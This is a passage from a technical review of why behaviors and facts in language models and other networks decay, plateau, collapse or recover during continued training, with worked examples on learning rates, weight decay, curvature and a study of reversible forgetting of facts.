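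In one example, several models failed to give a new bus route number under greedy decoding but gave it in at least one of 64 samples. A comparison model retrained without the deleted material did the same. The old number was 666 and the new one 669, which a model might guess, so sampling results need a reference level, just as accuracy does. The methods ranked roughly the same under both kinds of decoding, so greedy tests were less reliable for measuring how much material remained than for identifying which method removed the most.

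Exact-match scoring also changes the shape of the curve. If an answer has k parts and the model gets each right independently with probability s, it gets all of them right with probability s^k, as *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) sets out. If s falls in equal steps from 0.95 to 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65, the exact-match score for a ten-part answer falls from 0.60 to 0.20, 0.06 and 0.01. A steady decline in s therefore looks like a fast drop followed by a plateau near zero. Tests that require a long passage word for word are especially prone to this effect, though real tokens are not independent.

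A language model judge that grades replies as refusals or non-refusals also introduces a cutoff. If refusals gradually become shorter and less firm, the judge will record no change until they pass the cutoff, and then a sudden loss. Reisizadeh and colleagues used a yes-or-no judge for one benchmark and a three-level scale for another, and the extra level can register partial leaks.

Some bends in the curve don't come from the metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that as language models improved during pretraining, the same threshold appeared in accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and a squared-error score. Probability is also bounded, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. The clusters among the addition models are stronger evidence, since they persisted when the researchers replaced exact matching with the highest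 loss on any single token.

### When loss falls and recall falls too

A low loss does not guarantee that a model can use what it has read. Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, trained three language models on updated versions of Wikipedia articles and asked factual questions after each pass. Perplexity fell steadily, while recall rose and fell. With one method, recall in OLMo, a 7-billion-weight model, reached 49% after two passes and then declined.

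In a longer run, they trained a one-billion-weight Llama model on 100 articles for 100 passes. Recall peaked at 37% to 38% between the third and fifth passes, then dropped to between 20% and 23% and stayed there. In their other results, the original model's recall was about 30%, so the plateau was below the level before any of this training. This shows why a plateau above zero can be misleading. The facts were in the training data the whole time, so this differs from continued training on other material.

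Mousavi and colleagues conclude that the model briefly acquired the facts and then overwrote them. But in their control tests, accuracy on unrelated multiple-choice questions fell from 50% to below 30%, close to guessing, within ten passes. The model may have partly lost the ability to answer questions while still storing some of the missing facts.

Their counts of learned and forgotten subjects also depend on a cutoff. A subject counted as learned if average recall over its ten questions was at least 60%. One changed answer could move a subject across that cutoff, so some of the repeated learning and forgetting they describe may be small changes in recall around 60%.

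### Learning rates and missed dips

Developers commonly lower the learning rate toward zero as training proceeds, which flattens any decay curve plotted against steps because the weights change less with each step. If the rate falls in a straight line, the first half of the steps contains 75% of the summed learning rate, and the last tenth contains only 1%. If a behavior decays exponentially with that sum, starting at 1 and falling to 0.30 by the halfway point, it will reach about 0.20 near the end and appear to level off. It would resume falling if the rate rose again.

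Wang, Tissue and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models*, found that the summed learning rate S predicts the damage to old knowledge better than the step count does. They trained models with up to 1.7 billion weights on general web text and then on a more specialized collection. The rise in loss on the web text, compared with continued training on it, followed

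ΔL = B·(1 − (1 + E·S)^(−β))

where B, E and β are fitted constants. The rise is steep at first and approaches B. Wang and colleagues expect the loss eventually to match that of a model trained only on the new collection. In that case the plateau is simply the reference level, with no lasting benefit from the earlier training. Feng and colleagues' clock, which measures the distance the weights have moved, addresses the same problem.

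A learning-rate schedule can also exaggerate the fast phase. Developers often raise the learning rate before a new stage of training. *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that this temporarily raised the loss on the old data even when the "new" data were the same collection, so a change of data could not have caused the rise. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024), a constant low rate caused the least forgetting, whether the new data were similar English text or German text. The loss on the old text was still higher than after training on both collections together, so the learning rate explains only part of the forgetting.

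Widely spaced tests can also miss a fall and a recovery between them. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, called such temporary drops the stability gap. They trained an image classifier on 20 tasks in sequence while rehearsing some old examples. When they tested after every step, the lowest accuracy on each earlier task averaged 0.5%. With a test every 1,000 steps, it averaged 3.6%. At the end of training, average accuracy over all tasks was 32.9%. The lowest of many noisy scores is bound to be somewhat lower than the lowest of a few, but the accuracy curves also show sharp drops followed by partial recovery.

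The same dips occur in reinforcement learning. In *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026) trained agents on simple balancing tasks with full access to all earlier tasks. With all four algorithms, performance on an old task dropped sharply after at least one switch, then recovered partly or completely. They detected the drops by testing every 15 steps early in each task. For two of the algorithms, agents with weights on a straight line between the starting and final weights performed well throughout, so the dip came from the route training took.

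### Checks for a real plateau

The mean score can stay flat and hide a loss if some groups of items fall while others rise. A researcher can look for such averaging effects by following the same items throughout and plotting easy and hard ones separately. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends this for apparent jumps in ability, along with continuous scores and varied prompts, and the advice applies equally to apparent plateaus. The researcher should sort the items before the decay begins, because sorting them by what survives would create a stable group through selection alone.

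Log-odds and repeated sampling can show whether accuracy has merely reached its floor. Both need the same measurements on a model that never learned the behavior, and a control task helps detect general damage. To rule out the schedule as the cause of a plateau, the learning rate should stay constant through the late part of the run. If a finished run ended with a learning rate near zero, training can resume at a higher rate. A comparison run at that rate on the original data can show how much harm the increase does by itself.

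Tests should be frequent at the start and can then be spaced further apart, such as after 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 steps. A power law with γ = 0.1 and β = 0.5 falls to 0.30 after 100 steps, 0.10 after 1,000 and 0.03 after 10,000. Between steps 1,000 and 1,100 it loses only half a percentage point, so extending a run by 10% is unlikely to reveal the decline. Running several times longer is a much better test, especially if the researcher fits formulas with and without a constant to the early data and compares how well they predict the rest.

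## Why parts of one behavior decay at different rates

A behavior can decay in a fast phase and then a slow one even when a test covers a single item and uses a continuous measure. The behavior depends on many directions in the weights, and continued training moves the model along some of them much faster than others. The simplest account assumes that the shape of the loss never changes. It applies to decay that is a side effect of other training, and it explains both phases and one kind of plateau.

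### Steep, flat and unused directions

A direction in the weights is a fixed pattern of changes to many weights at once. Moving a model along some directions raises the loss on the new data sharply, while moving it along others makes little difference. The curvature of a direction, h, measures how sharply. Close to a minimum, most smooth losses are shaped roughly like a bowl, so suppose that the loss on the new data is exactly

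L_new(w) = ½ Σ h_i (w_i − m_i)²

Here w_i is the model's position along direction i, and m_i is the best position for the new data. The slope along direction i is h_i(w_i − m_i). Each gradient step with learning rate η therefore multiplies the remaining distance to m_i by 1 − ηh_i. After t small steps, the model has covered a fraction of about

1 − e^(−η h_i t)

of the original distance. It moves quickly along steep directions and slowly along flat ones. If h_i is zero, the new data do not depend on that direction at all, and the model never moves along it.

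Suppose that the strength of an old behavior is a sum of contributions from different directions, and that each contribution shrinks to zero as the model approaches m_i. In an invented example, the contributions start at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and decay at rates of 0.1, 0.001 and 0 per step.

| Step | Steep direction | Flat direction | Unused direction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
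| 50 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The behavior's total strength is a sum of decaying exponentials plus a constant. Half of it disappears within 50 steps, and the next 30% takes several thousand. At the plateau, the model's position along the unused direction is exactly where the earlier training left it.

The curve looks different if the test measures the loss on the old data. *Sculpting Subspaces* (2025) approximates the rise in old loss as

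ΔL_old ≈ ½ Δwᵀ H_old Δw

where Δw is the total change in the weights and H_old contains the curvatures of the old loss. The approximation assumes that the earlier training had nearly reached a minimum. Damage then requires a direction along which the new training moves the model and the old loss is also steep. Because the damage grows with the square of the distance, the old loss rises slowly in the very first steps, even though the weights are moving fastest then.

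### Different relearning times from one plateau

When training on the old data resumes, the curvature of the old loss sets the speed of recovery. Suppose two models have both leveled off at 0.20 and are retrained with a learning rate of 0.01. Along the lost directions, the old loss has a curvature of 1 in the first model and 0.01 in the second. After 100 steps, the first model has recovered to 0.71 and the second only to 0.21. The first recovers 100 times faster, a difference that could not have been predicted from the two plateaus.

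This example assumes that the test measures something other than the loss used for relearning, because a shift along a direction where the old loss is flat would hardly raise that loss. The assumption is realistic if, for example, the test contains many prompts of a kind that is rare in the relearning data.

### How overlap between tasks affects forgetting

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, worked out where such training ends for linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of its inputs. They assumed that many settings of the weights fit each task perfectly. Gradient descent then ends at the perfect fit closest to its starting point. It changes the weights only along the directions that the new examples use and leaves all perpendicular directions unchanged.

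They also assumed that a single setting of the weights could solve every task. For two tasks learned once each, the average loss at the end is at most

½ cos²θ (1 − cos²θ)

where θ is the angle between the directions that the two tasks use (if there are several angles, the worst one counts). On this scale, a model with all its weights at zero has a loss of at most 1. The bound is zero at 0° and at 90°, and it peaks at 0.125 at 45°. Perpendicular tasks don't interfere, and with fully overlapping ones, learning the new task also rehearses the old. The second result depends on the tasks agreeing. If the new examples require opposite answers to the same inputs, full overlap means full loss.

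A plateau from unused directions also depends on the new data staying the same, since a later dataset may use directions that an earlier one did not. Evron and colleagues built long sequences in which each task closely resembles the one before it, but most tasks conflict almost as much as possible with the final one. A model that learns each task once forgets nearly everything. If the tasks instead repeat in a fixed cycle or in random order, forgetting shrinks toward zero.

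Other theorists have studied student networks that learn to copy a teacher network's outputs, with a new teacher for each task. According to Evron and colleagues, *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (2021) also found that a two-layer student forgets most when its teachers are moderately similar. *Statistical Mechanical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2021) found that a single-layer linear student can avoid catastrophic forgetting when the tasks have dissimilar inputs but similar rules for mapping them to outputs. Even this linear student can forget an old task and then partly recover it while training further on the new one.

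Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, derived a formula that predicts forgetting before training on the new task begins. They treated the network as linear in its weights near its current setting. If training on the new task B runs until it fits perfectly, the outputs on the old task A change by

Δf_A = −K_AB K_BB⁻¹ r_B

Here r_B is the model's initial error on task B. K_BB measures how much the gradients of the new examples overlap with each other, and K_AB measures how much they overlap with those of the old examples. If K_AB is zero, the old outputs do not change. When only the last layer trains, the formula is exact, and on two image models the predicted changes pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the actual ones.

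In small image classifiers, one to six patterns of output change accounted for 50% to 90% of the forgetting, which supports the idea that a few directions cause most forgetting. However, the formula gives only the end result, so it does not show whether those directions also changed first. It is also only a local approximation for training that changes the whole network.

### Do new tasks leave old directions alone?

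Unused directions can sustain a plateau only if much of the old behavior lies in them. Kallel, Jamoussi and colleagues (2026) found in *A Spectral Perspective on Catastrophic Forgetting* that new tasks disproportionately change the directions on which old tasks depend. They broke each weight matrix into modes, each of which turns one input direction into one output direction with a certain strength. In a random matrix, the strengths fall within a predictable range, and training moves some of them outside it. They call the modes outside the range the spectral edge.

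Three networks were trained on four tasks each, including a GPT-2 model trained on English, mathematical text, code and German in turn. In one layer of an image classifier, the parts of the matrix that involve the strongest edge modes contain 11% of the entries but received 39% of the squared weight change during the second task. This concentration was predictable before training on the second task began. In three example layers, one from each network, inputs from that task already activated these modes 6.3 to 7.3 times more strongly than average modes inside the random range. The new inputs reach a layer through earlier layers shaped by the first task, so they tend to arrive along the same directions as the old ones.

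To test whether the overlap causes forgetting, Kallel and colleagues blocked changes to the edge while the networks learned later tasks. In the image classifier, this reduced forgetting from 54% to 28% of the network's original gains on the earlier tasks. Blocking the same number of other modes reduced it only to 51%. In GPT-2, protecting the edge reduced forgetting by only about a tenth. When they fine-tuned a pretrained GPT-2 on four classification tasks, protecting the edge reduced the rise in loss on general web text from 0.31 to 0.24 nats per token (a nat is the natural-logarithm unit of loss).

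These results limit how much of a behavior unused directions are likely to preserve, but they do not rule out such plateaus. The weak effect in GPT-2 shows that changes outside the edge also cause much of the damage. After the fourth task, 97% of the edge modes from the first task were still in the edge in the image classifier, and 81% in GPT-2, although losses on the earlier tasks had risen. New training had changed how the layers connect these input and output directions while leaving most of the directions in place. Finding an old direction in the weights therefore does not show that the behavior still works or would return easily.

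### Plateaus held up by the new data

A behavior can also level off because the new data still teach some of it. Ordinary web text, for instance, repeats many facts that a model learned earlier. Suppose that each training step removes a fraction e of the behavior's current strength s and restores a fraction r of what is missing:

change in s per step = −e·s + r·(1 − s)

The two effects balance at s = r / (r + e). With e = 0.02 and r = 0.005, the behavior settles at a strength of 0.20, as in the example with unused directions. The same formula applies to items that a model loses and regains at constant rates, but here it describes the strength of a single behavior.

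This plateau, however, has nearly the opposite cause. The new loss is steep along this direction, and its minimum happens to be at a strength of 0.20. Removing the reinforcing examples from the data lowers the behavior's strength to 0.07 after 50 steps and 0.03 after 100. A plateau caused by unused directions would stay at 0.20, because it doesn't depend on those examples. Removing the examples therefore distinguishes the two kinds of plateau, even when their heights are the same.

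Both kinds may occur among the memorized passages that Eichin and colleagues studied. Rare passages may persist because later training leaves the directions they depend on unused, while frequent ones may persist because they are repeated. Marek and colleagues deliberately used the same kind of reinforcement when they mixed old examples generated by the model itself into training.

### Natural ungrokking

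In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) studied a grammatical rule that small language models, with 11.5 million weights, learn and then lose during a single training run. The title refers to grokking, in which a network starts to generalize long after it has fitted its training data. After a prompt such as "Sue cried because", the rule calls for "she", although "he" is more common in the training text overall. In one run on web text, accuracy on prompts with female names reached 0.94 by step 925 but was near zero by step 3,500. The model still answered correctly when the name was male.

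The rule survived in all nine runs on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories where examples of the rule are common, and in none of the runs on web text. These runs test whether a learned behavior needs enough examples in the training data to last. They are not continued training in the strict sense, because each run used the same kind of data throughout.

The two collections differ in many ways, so Li and Sreedhar also edited the stories. They tested a second rule, the use of "an" before a vowel, by changing "an" to "a" in a chosen share of cases and training new models on the edited text. The second column below shows the share of the remaining evidence that favors "an". If each example has the same effect, this share equals the level r / (r + e).

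| Cases changed | Evidence for "an" | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96% | 96% |
| 50% | 48% | 67% |
| 67% | 32% | 49% |
| 75% | 24% | 29% |
| 90% | 10% | 13% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

Accuracy fell with every increase in counterevidence, while unrelated rules stayed intact. The two columns are similar partly by chance, because the test counts an answer as right if the correct option is even slightly more probable. Because these models were trained on the edited text from the start, the table shows the final balance between two competing habits, not how a well-learned habit decays once training stops supporting it.

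The same scoring rule hides how much probability "she" retains in the web runs. On a separate set of prompts with female names, the models trained on the full web text ended with "she" about 0.52 nats less probable than "he". Accuracy is close to zero, but "she" still gets about 37% of the probability that the two words share. This may not be a remnant of the learned rule. By the end, the model's internal activity at the point of prediction carried almost no information about whether the name was male or female, so the 37% could simply reflect how common "she" is in general. The loss of that information also makes it unlikely that the learned rule was intact but overridden.

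Li and Sreedhar inserted sentences with the correct pronouns into the web text, at up to three times the density that sustains the rule in TinyStories, but no run passed their test for recovery of the rule. They then concentrated the extra sentences in the first 2,400 steps, before the rule usually collapses. One of three models reached perfect accuracy while it was receiving these sentences and lost the rule after they stopped. The reinforcement account predicts this result, but it comes from only one run.

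The other failures are harder to explain by a simple balance of two rates, in which more support always means a higher plateau. They may have occurred because the inserted sentences used names that did not appear in the test. A model could learn the pronouns for those names without strengthening the general rule, which would make the effective reinforcement much weaker than the density suggests. Li and Sreedhar favor the explanation that the rules a model keeps are fixed early, but they did not measure this directly.

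The rule also appeared early and then collapsed in the smaller models of the public Pythia series, but not in those with 410 million weights or more. Li and Sreedhar have not tried the edits on models that large.

### Weight decay as a clock

Developers often train with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In AdamW, a widely used optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), a step has the form

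w_new = (1 − ηλ)·w_old − η·u

where λ is the strength of the weight decay and u is the update computed from the gradients. Along directions that matter for the new data, the updates counteract the shrinkage. Along unused directions nothing does, so whatever the earlier training stored there fades as e^(−ηλt). The time constant, after which 37% remains, is 1/(ηλ) steps.

With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, the time constant is about 33,000 steps. An unused contribution of 0.20 would fall to 0.15 after 10,000 steps and to 0.01 after 100,000. With η = 0.00001 and λ = 0.01, as in a gentle fine-tuning run, the time constant is 10 million steps, and 10,000 steps remove only 0.1% of the contribution. Under weight decay, a plateau from unused directions is therefore a very slow decline that may not be visible within a run. Weight decay did not cause the collapse on web text in Li and Sreedhar's experiments,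 because those runs did not use it.

*How to set AdamW's weight decay* (2024) treats the weights as a moving average of past updates, with an averaging time of 1/(ηλ). In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2026) tested whether this time also governs which training data a model retains. They measured the loss of fully trained language models on each training batch and plotted the losses in the original training order, which they call a training re-evaluation curve. All the batches came from the same mixture of text, and the models had seen each one once, so equal retention would give a flat curve. Instead, the loss was lowest for batches from a particular stretch of training, often a late one, and the loss on forgotten early batches was about as high as on unseen text.

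To compare runs of different lengths, Bergsma and colleagues divided the averaging time by the total number of steps T:

τ = 1 / (ηλT)

At a constant learning rate and τ = 0.1, an update from the middle of training has less than 1% of the influence of one from the end. The experiments used models with 610 million weights. They varied the learning rate, the weight decay and the batch size one at a time, each over a sixteenfold range. Batch size matters because it determines how many steps a given amount of text takes. Runs with the same τ produced curves of nearly the same shape, whichever setting had changed. The shape also largely matched across models with 111 million to 3.3 billion weights.

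This is strong evidence that τ controls when the remembered stretch occurs, but it does not show how much a model remembers, because the researchers rescaled the curves to run from 0 to 1. The actual dip in loss was smaller in models trained on more text per weight. Weight decay is also not the only cause of forgetting. As λ approached zero, the curves settled into a common shape that still had a dip.

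Bergsma and colleagues attribute the rest to movement of the minimum itself. An update that lowered the loss on a batch early in training may no longer do so after the network has changed. They predict the rescaled curve with the formula

1 − c(f)^0.5 · f^m

where f is the fraction of training completed when the batch appeared, c(f) is that update's share in the final average, and m is a fitted exponent. The factor f^m reduces the influence of early batches. With this correction, the correlation between predicted and measured curves was about 98%.

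One comparison used two models with 3.9 billion weights, trained on the same data with the same settings, but one started from random weights and the other from a model that had finished pretraining. For the pretrained model, c(f) alone predicted the curve well, while for the model that started from random weights it did so only near the very end. The averaging time may therefore be a better guide to continued training than to pretraining, though this is a single pair of runs.

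Data seen very late in training can also have little effect, because the learning rate is by then too low for the model to learn much from them. Bergsma and colleagues use this to explain why the largest Llama 3 model gained nothing from a final stage of training on mathematics problems. They calculate that this stage lasted about three steps, at a learning rate near zero. When they continued training the 3.9-billion-weight model, a block of mathematical text improved its performance on mathematics more when they placed it halfway through than at the end.

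Two other studies are consistent with gradual erosion but do not isolate its cause. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) inserted single batches at nine points in pretraining. The loss on each batch drifted back toward that of a model that had never seen it, with no sign of a lasting plateau short of that level. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that the gap between training loss and loss on unseen text shrinks steadily as weight decay increases. The smaller gap could reflect faster forgetting, but stronger weight decay may also prevent some memorization in the first place.

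### Where the linear picture fails

Treating the loss as a bowl assumes that its directions and their curvatures stay fixed. This is nearly true of a network whose internal features, the patterns its layers detect, hardly change during training. Theorists call such training lazy, and training that changes the features rich. For lazy training, *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) proves that forgetting can be arbitrarily small under certain conditions, even when nothing in the training is designed to prevent it.

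Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Lazy*, varied how much an image classifier's features could change, on a scale from 0 (lazy) to 1 (rich). When the network learned groups of images in sequence, forgetting stayed low up to about 0.1 and then rose sharply. When it trained on all the images together, letting its features change more always helped. Making the network wider reduced forgetting only if it also made the training lazier.

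In a rich network, a direction that the new data do not use at first may become important once the features change. A plateau that looks permanent in the linear model could then begin to fall even if the data stay the same. Theorems about lazy training cannot rule this out because they apply to the networks where it is least likely.

Optimizers such as AdamW also differ from plain gradient descent by adding a running average of past gradients, known as momentum, to each step. *A Step Towards Forgetting* (Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson, 2026) examined how momentum affects fine-tuning in three families of language models. The models gave less and less total probability to the set of old answers, but usually got better at telling the right answer in that set from the wrong ones. Over the course of training, the current gradient counteracted this loss of probability, while the stored gradient history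 contributed to it, mainly through older gradients from the new task. In longer runs with Adam, a closely related optimizer, clearing that history led to a lower final loss on the old task.

Bergsma and colleagues, by contrast, found that turning momentum off barely changed the shape of their re-evaluation curves. The two findings are compatible because those curves cover entire runs on one mixture of text, whereas Ruscio and colleagues measured what happens when a model learns a new task. After such a switch, the optimizer's next update can weaken the old behavior even if the current gradients of the old and new tasks point in compatible directions, so comparing those gradients can give a wrong prediction of the update's effect.

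## Why old facts can collapse, return and then erode

In experiments by Palit and colleagues, recall of old facts fell steeply, partly returned while the model trained only on new facts, and then declined slowly. The simplest linear account of decay does not predict the partial return, because it assumes that each part of an old behavior either shrinks or stays the same, so the behavior's total strength never rises. Palit and colleagues traced the steep fall to a change that moves all the old facts together, and the slow decline to changes specific to each fact. The old facts decayed as a side effect of learning new ones, not through deliberate removal.

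### Two sets of old facts and two sets of new ones

The experiments use synthetic biographies, short texts about invented people. Each person has a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer, which the texts state in templates like "The hometown of [name] is [city]". Experimenters can control exactly which facts a model has seen, and the model cannot work out any fact from the others.

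Palit and colleagues randomly split the possible answers for each attribute into two halves. The 2,000 people in set A had answers from the first half, and the 2,000 in set B had answers from the second. They trained a small transformer on both sets together until it recalled every fact, then fine-tuned it on 500 new people without showing it the old ones again. The new people's answers came from both halves in one version (set C) and only from the second half, like B's, in the other (set B′). They measured how often the model's top guess for the first token of an answer was right, using sentence templates it had not seen for that person.

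In a standard transformer, fine-tuning on C slowly lowered recall of the old facts, to 94% after 1,000 steps. Fine-tuning on B′ hardly affected B at first, but recall of A fell to 53% by step 30, climbed back to 93%, and then eroded to about 75%. In a simpler version without feed-forward layers (the layers that process each token separately), recall of A dropped to 12% and was only 29% after 1,200 steps.

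The facts about the old and new people share only the kind of sentence and the range of answers. Changing that range turned a slow decline into a collapse, even though the model, the old facts and the amount of new material stayed the same.

### A minimal memory

To find the cause, Palit and colleagues built a very small network that goes through the same three stages. It stores each fact i as a link between a key, which stands for the question, and a value, which stands for the answer. The keys have the form

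k_i = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · e_i

Here μ is a direction that all the keys share, e_i is a random direction specific to fact i, and α sets how much the keys have in common. In the biographies, the shared part corresponds roughly to the sentence templates and the specific part to the person's name. The network turns a key into an answer in three steps:

h_i = W₁ k_i

x_i = √d · h_i / ‖h_i‖

p_i = softmax(W₂ x_i)

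The hidden state h_i is a vector of d numbers. The second step, normalization, gives every hidden state the same length, so only its direction matters. The readout weights W₂ then give each possible answer a score (its logit), and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

In the basic setup, each of the sets A, B and B′ contains 128 facts, there are 32 possible answers, and α is 0.5. Recall of A fell to 17%, returned to about 55% and then slowly declined. Palit and colleagues changed one factor at a time to see which mattered.

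| Change | Effect on recall of A |
|---|---|
| None | Collapses, partly returns, then erodes |
| Keys share less | Collapses more slowly, until only a gradual decline remains |
| New answers come from both halves | Declines gradually |
| No normalization, or a different operation (ReLU) in its place | Collapses and does not return |

So the collapse needs keys with a shared part and new answers concentrated in one region, while the return also needs normalization.

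### How one shift hides many facts

When the network learns a new fact, it changes W₁, which moves the hidden state of every other fact with a similar key. The specific parts of the keys are nearly perpendicular to one another, so any two keys overlap by about α. An old hidden state h_a therefore moves at a rate of approximately

dh_a/dt ≈ −α · δ̄_B

where t is training time and δ̄_B is the average error of the new facts, measured as the gradient of their loss with respect to their hidden states. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on which old fact a is, so all the old hidden states shift together.

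With B′, this common shift favors the second half of the answers. The model at first spreads its guesses about the new people over both halves, but all the correct answers lie in the second, so every new fact pushes toward that half. When the new answers come from both halves, the old hidden states still move together almost as far, but the push toward either half is only a tenth as strong.

Suppose the correct answer to an old question scores 8, the next-best answer in the same half scores 5, and the best answer in the other half scores 3. If the shift adds 6 to every answer in the other half, the best of them scores 9, and the model gets the question wrong. But the model still ranks the correct answer above the others in the same half, and subtracting the 6 would restore the correct response.

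The measurements are consistent with this explanation. When recall of A was at its lowest, 17%, the minimal network still ranked the correct answer first within its half for 93% of the facts. In the transformer without feed-forward layers, the figures were 12% and 86%. In a test of recall alone, most of these facts would have appeared lost.

### Why the shift reverses

Let s be the distance that the average old hidden state has moved since fine-tuning began. To get a simple equation, Palit and colleagues assume that all the new hidden states also have a component of size s along this common direction, plus an individual part of size σ. Then

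ds/dt = α√d · σ(σγ_sh − sγ_ind) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

The two remaining quantities are margins. The shared margin γ_sh measures how much, on average, the common direction favors the correct new answers over the model's current predictions. The individual margin γ_ind measures the same thing for the individual parts of the hidden states. All the other factors are positive, so the shift grows when σγ_sh is larger than sγ_ind and shrinks when σγ_sh is smaller.

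At the start of fine-tuning, s is zero and γ_sh is positive, because the common direction helps the model find the right half of the answers. That advantage soon disappears, since the common direction cannot help the model choose within a half. But the shift keeps growing, because the model is confidently wrong about people it has never seen, which makes γ_ind negative. Since each hidden state has a fixed length, enlarging the common part shrinks the individual part, which lowers the loss as long as the individual parts point to wrong answers.

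Once the model has learned the new facts, their individual parts point to the right answers and γ_ind becomes positive. The common part then interferes with correct predictions, so training reduces it. The old hidden states share that part, so they move back too. For example, with σ = 1, s = 2 and γ_sh = 0.1, the expression in parentheses in the numerator is 2.1 if γ_ind is −1 and −1.9 if γ_ind is +1. In the second case, the shift shrinks toward a resting point of σγ_sh/γ_ind, or 0.1.

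Without normalization, enlarging the common part does not shrink the individual parts. The equation reduces to ds/dt = αγ_sh, which has no term that counteracts the shift.

Without the simplifying assumption, the equation reproduced the measured shift to within 1% of its range. This confirms how the shift responds to the margins. However, the calculation used margins measured during the same run, so it does not predict when they will change sign.

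The reversal comes late because the network learns what the new facts have in common much faster than what distinguishes them. The common part of their errors affects every hidden state with weight α, while the error of one new fact affects its own hidden state with weight 1/n, where n is the number of new facts. In the basic setup, these weights are 0.5 and 1/128, a ratio of 64. In the transformer without feed-forward layers, changing the learning rate and batch size moved the low point of recall from step 34 to step 100, but the model had always learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts by then. The end of the collapse therefore depends on how many of the new facts the model has learned rather than on the number of steps. With 125 new people instead of 500, however, recall of the old facts did not start to return until the model had learned 89% of the new ones.

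### Why recovery stays incomplete

The force that reverses the shift weakens as the errors on the new facts disappear, so the old hidden states return only partway. The readout also acquires a bias toward the new answers, which normalization does not reverse. When Palit and colleagues froze the readout during fine-tuning, recall of A recovered to 61% instead of 56%.

Meanwhile, the changes specific to each old fact accumulate, and its hidden state drifts toward the answers of the new facts with the most similar keys. When the minimal network got a fact from A wrong, it output the answer of the new fact with the closest key about twice as often as the answer of a randomly chosen new fact.

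Much of the loss measured in the slow phase of decay can be reversible loss left over from the initial collapse. After about 1,000 steps of fine-tuning the minimal network, long after the collapse had ended, removing the shared part of the change to W₁ raised recall of A from 55% to 91%. So about four-fifths of the loss was still loss of access.

Preventing the collapse does not necessarily preserve more facts in the end. When the researchers blocked all changes along the shared key direction throughout fine-tuning, recall of A never collapsed, but after 5,000 steps it was 45%, compared with 51% in ordinary training. With those changes blocked, the network may have relied more on changes specific to individual facts, the kind that cause the erosion.

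Showing the network some of the old facts again had a similarly uneven effect. With 16 of the 128 facts from A in the training mix, the lowest recall of the other 112 was 50% instead of 17%, but their final recall was only 62% instead of 54%. Rehearsing some facts limited the shift common to all of them, but did little to prevent changes specific to each of the others.

### Subtracting the shift in a transformer

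To test the explanation in the transformer, Palit and colleagues measured how much each possible answer's score had changed since fine-tuning began. For each attribute, they averaged these changes over the people in A and subtracted the averages from the current scores. In the transformer with feed-forward layers, this raised recall of A at the low point from 53% to 99%. It also removed the collapse from the whole curve, leaving only a slow decline.

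This is strong evidence that the facts were still in the weights. The researchers subtracted the same numbers for everyone, so the correction contained no information about where any particular person was born, and that information had to come from the fine-tuned model. The method is useful for diagnosis but is not a practical repair, because computing the average requires knowing which facts the model has lost and how it scored their answers before.

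The full collapse required both the common shift and the fact-specific changes. With only the common shift, measured as the average change, recall fell less than in the actual model. With only the fact-specific changes, recall did not collapse. The shift brings many old answers close to losing to other answers, and a small fact-specific change is then enough to make them lose.

Restoring different groups of weights to their earlier values showed which ones cause the shift. In the simpler transformer, 84% of the shift came from the attention weights that determine what information a layer passes on, and 11% from those that determine which tokens it draws on. In the transformer with feed-forward layers, about half came from those layers and about half from the attention weights that determine what information is passed on. The collapse therefore comes mainly from changes in what the network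 retrieves about a person, and much less from a failure to attend to the name.

### A pretrained language model

Palit and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a public language model with about one billion weights, on new facts. They tracked 422 facts that the model had learned from ordinary text and could already recall, such as companies' headquarters and people's citizenship. The answers to the new facts all began with different tokens from the answers to the old ones.

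The experiments used two kinds of new facts in separate runs. One kind was about invented people who were randomly assigned real companies, cities, countries and languages, so their names gave no clue to the answers. The other was about little-known real products and their manufacturers, where the product often gives a clue, as when a car model suggests a carmaker.

At several points in each run, the researchers also edited a copy of the model. For every weight matrix in its layers, they calculated the total change since fine-tuning began and removed the single strongest direction of that change. This direction accounted for about 15% of the squared size of a typical update. As a control, they removed a random direction of equal size. Recall of the old facts on the test prompts was 87% before fine-tuning.

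| New facts | Step | Old facts recalled | Strongest direction removed | Random direction removed | New facts recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 28% | 3% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 38% | 90% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 73% | 46% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 55% | 100% |

Recall first rose to about 93% in both runs. For most of the facts it had missed, the model already ranked the right answer above other possible answers, but it gave a higher probability to continuing the sentence with something other than an answer. Fine-tuning on texts full of direct answers corrected this. A decay curve can therefore start with an improvement that doesn't come from stronger memory.

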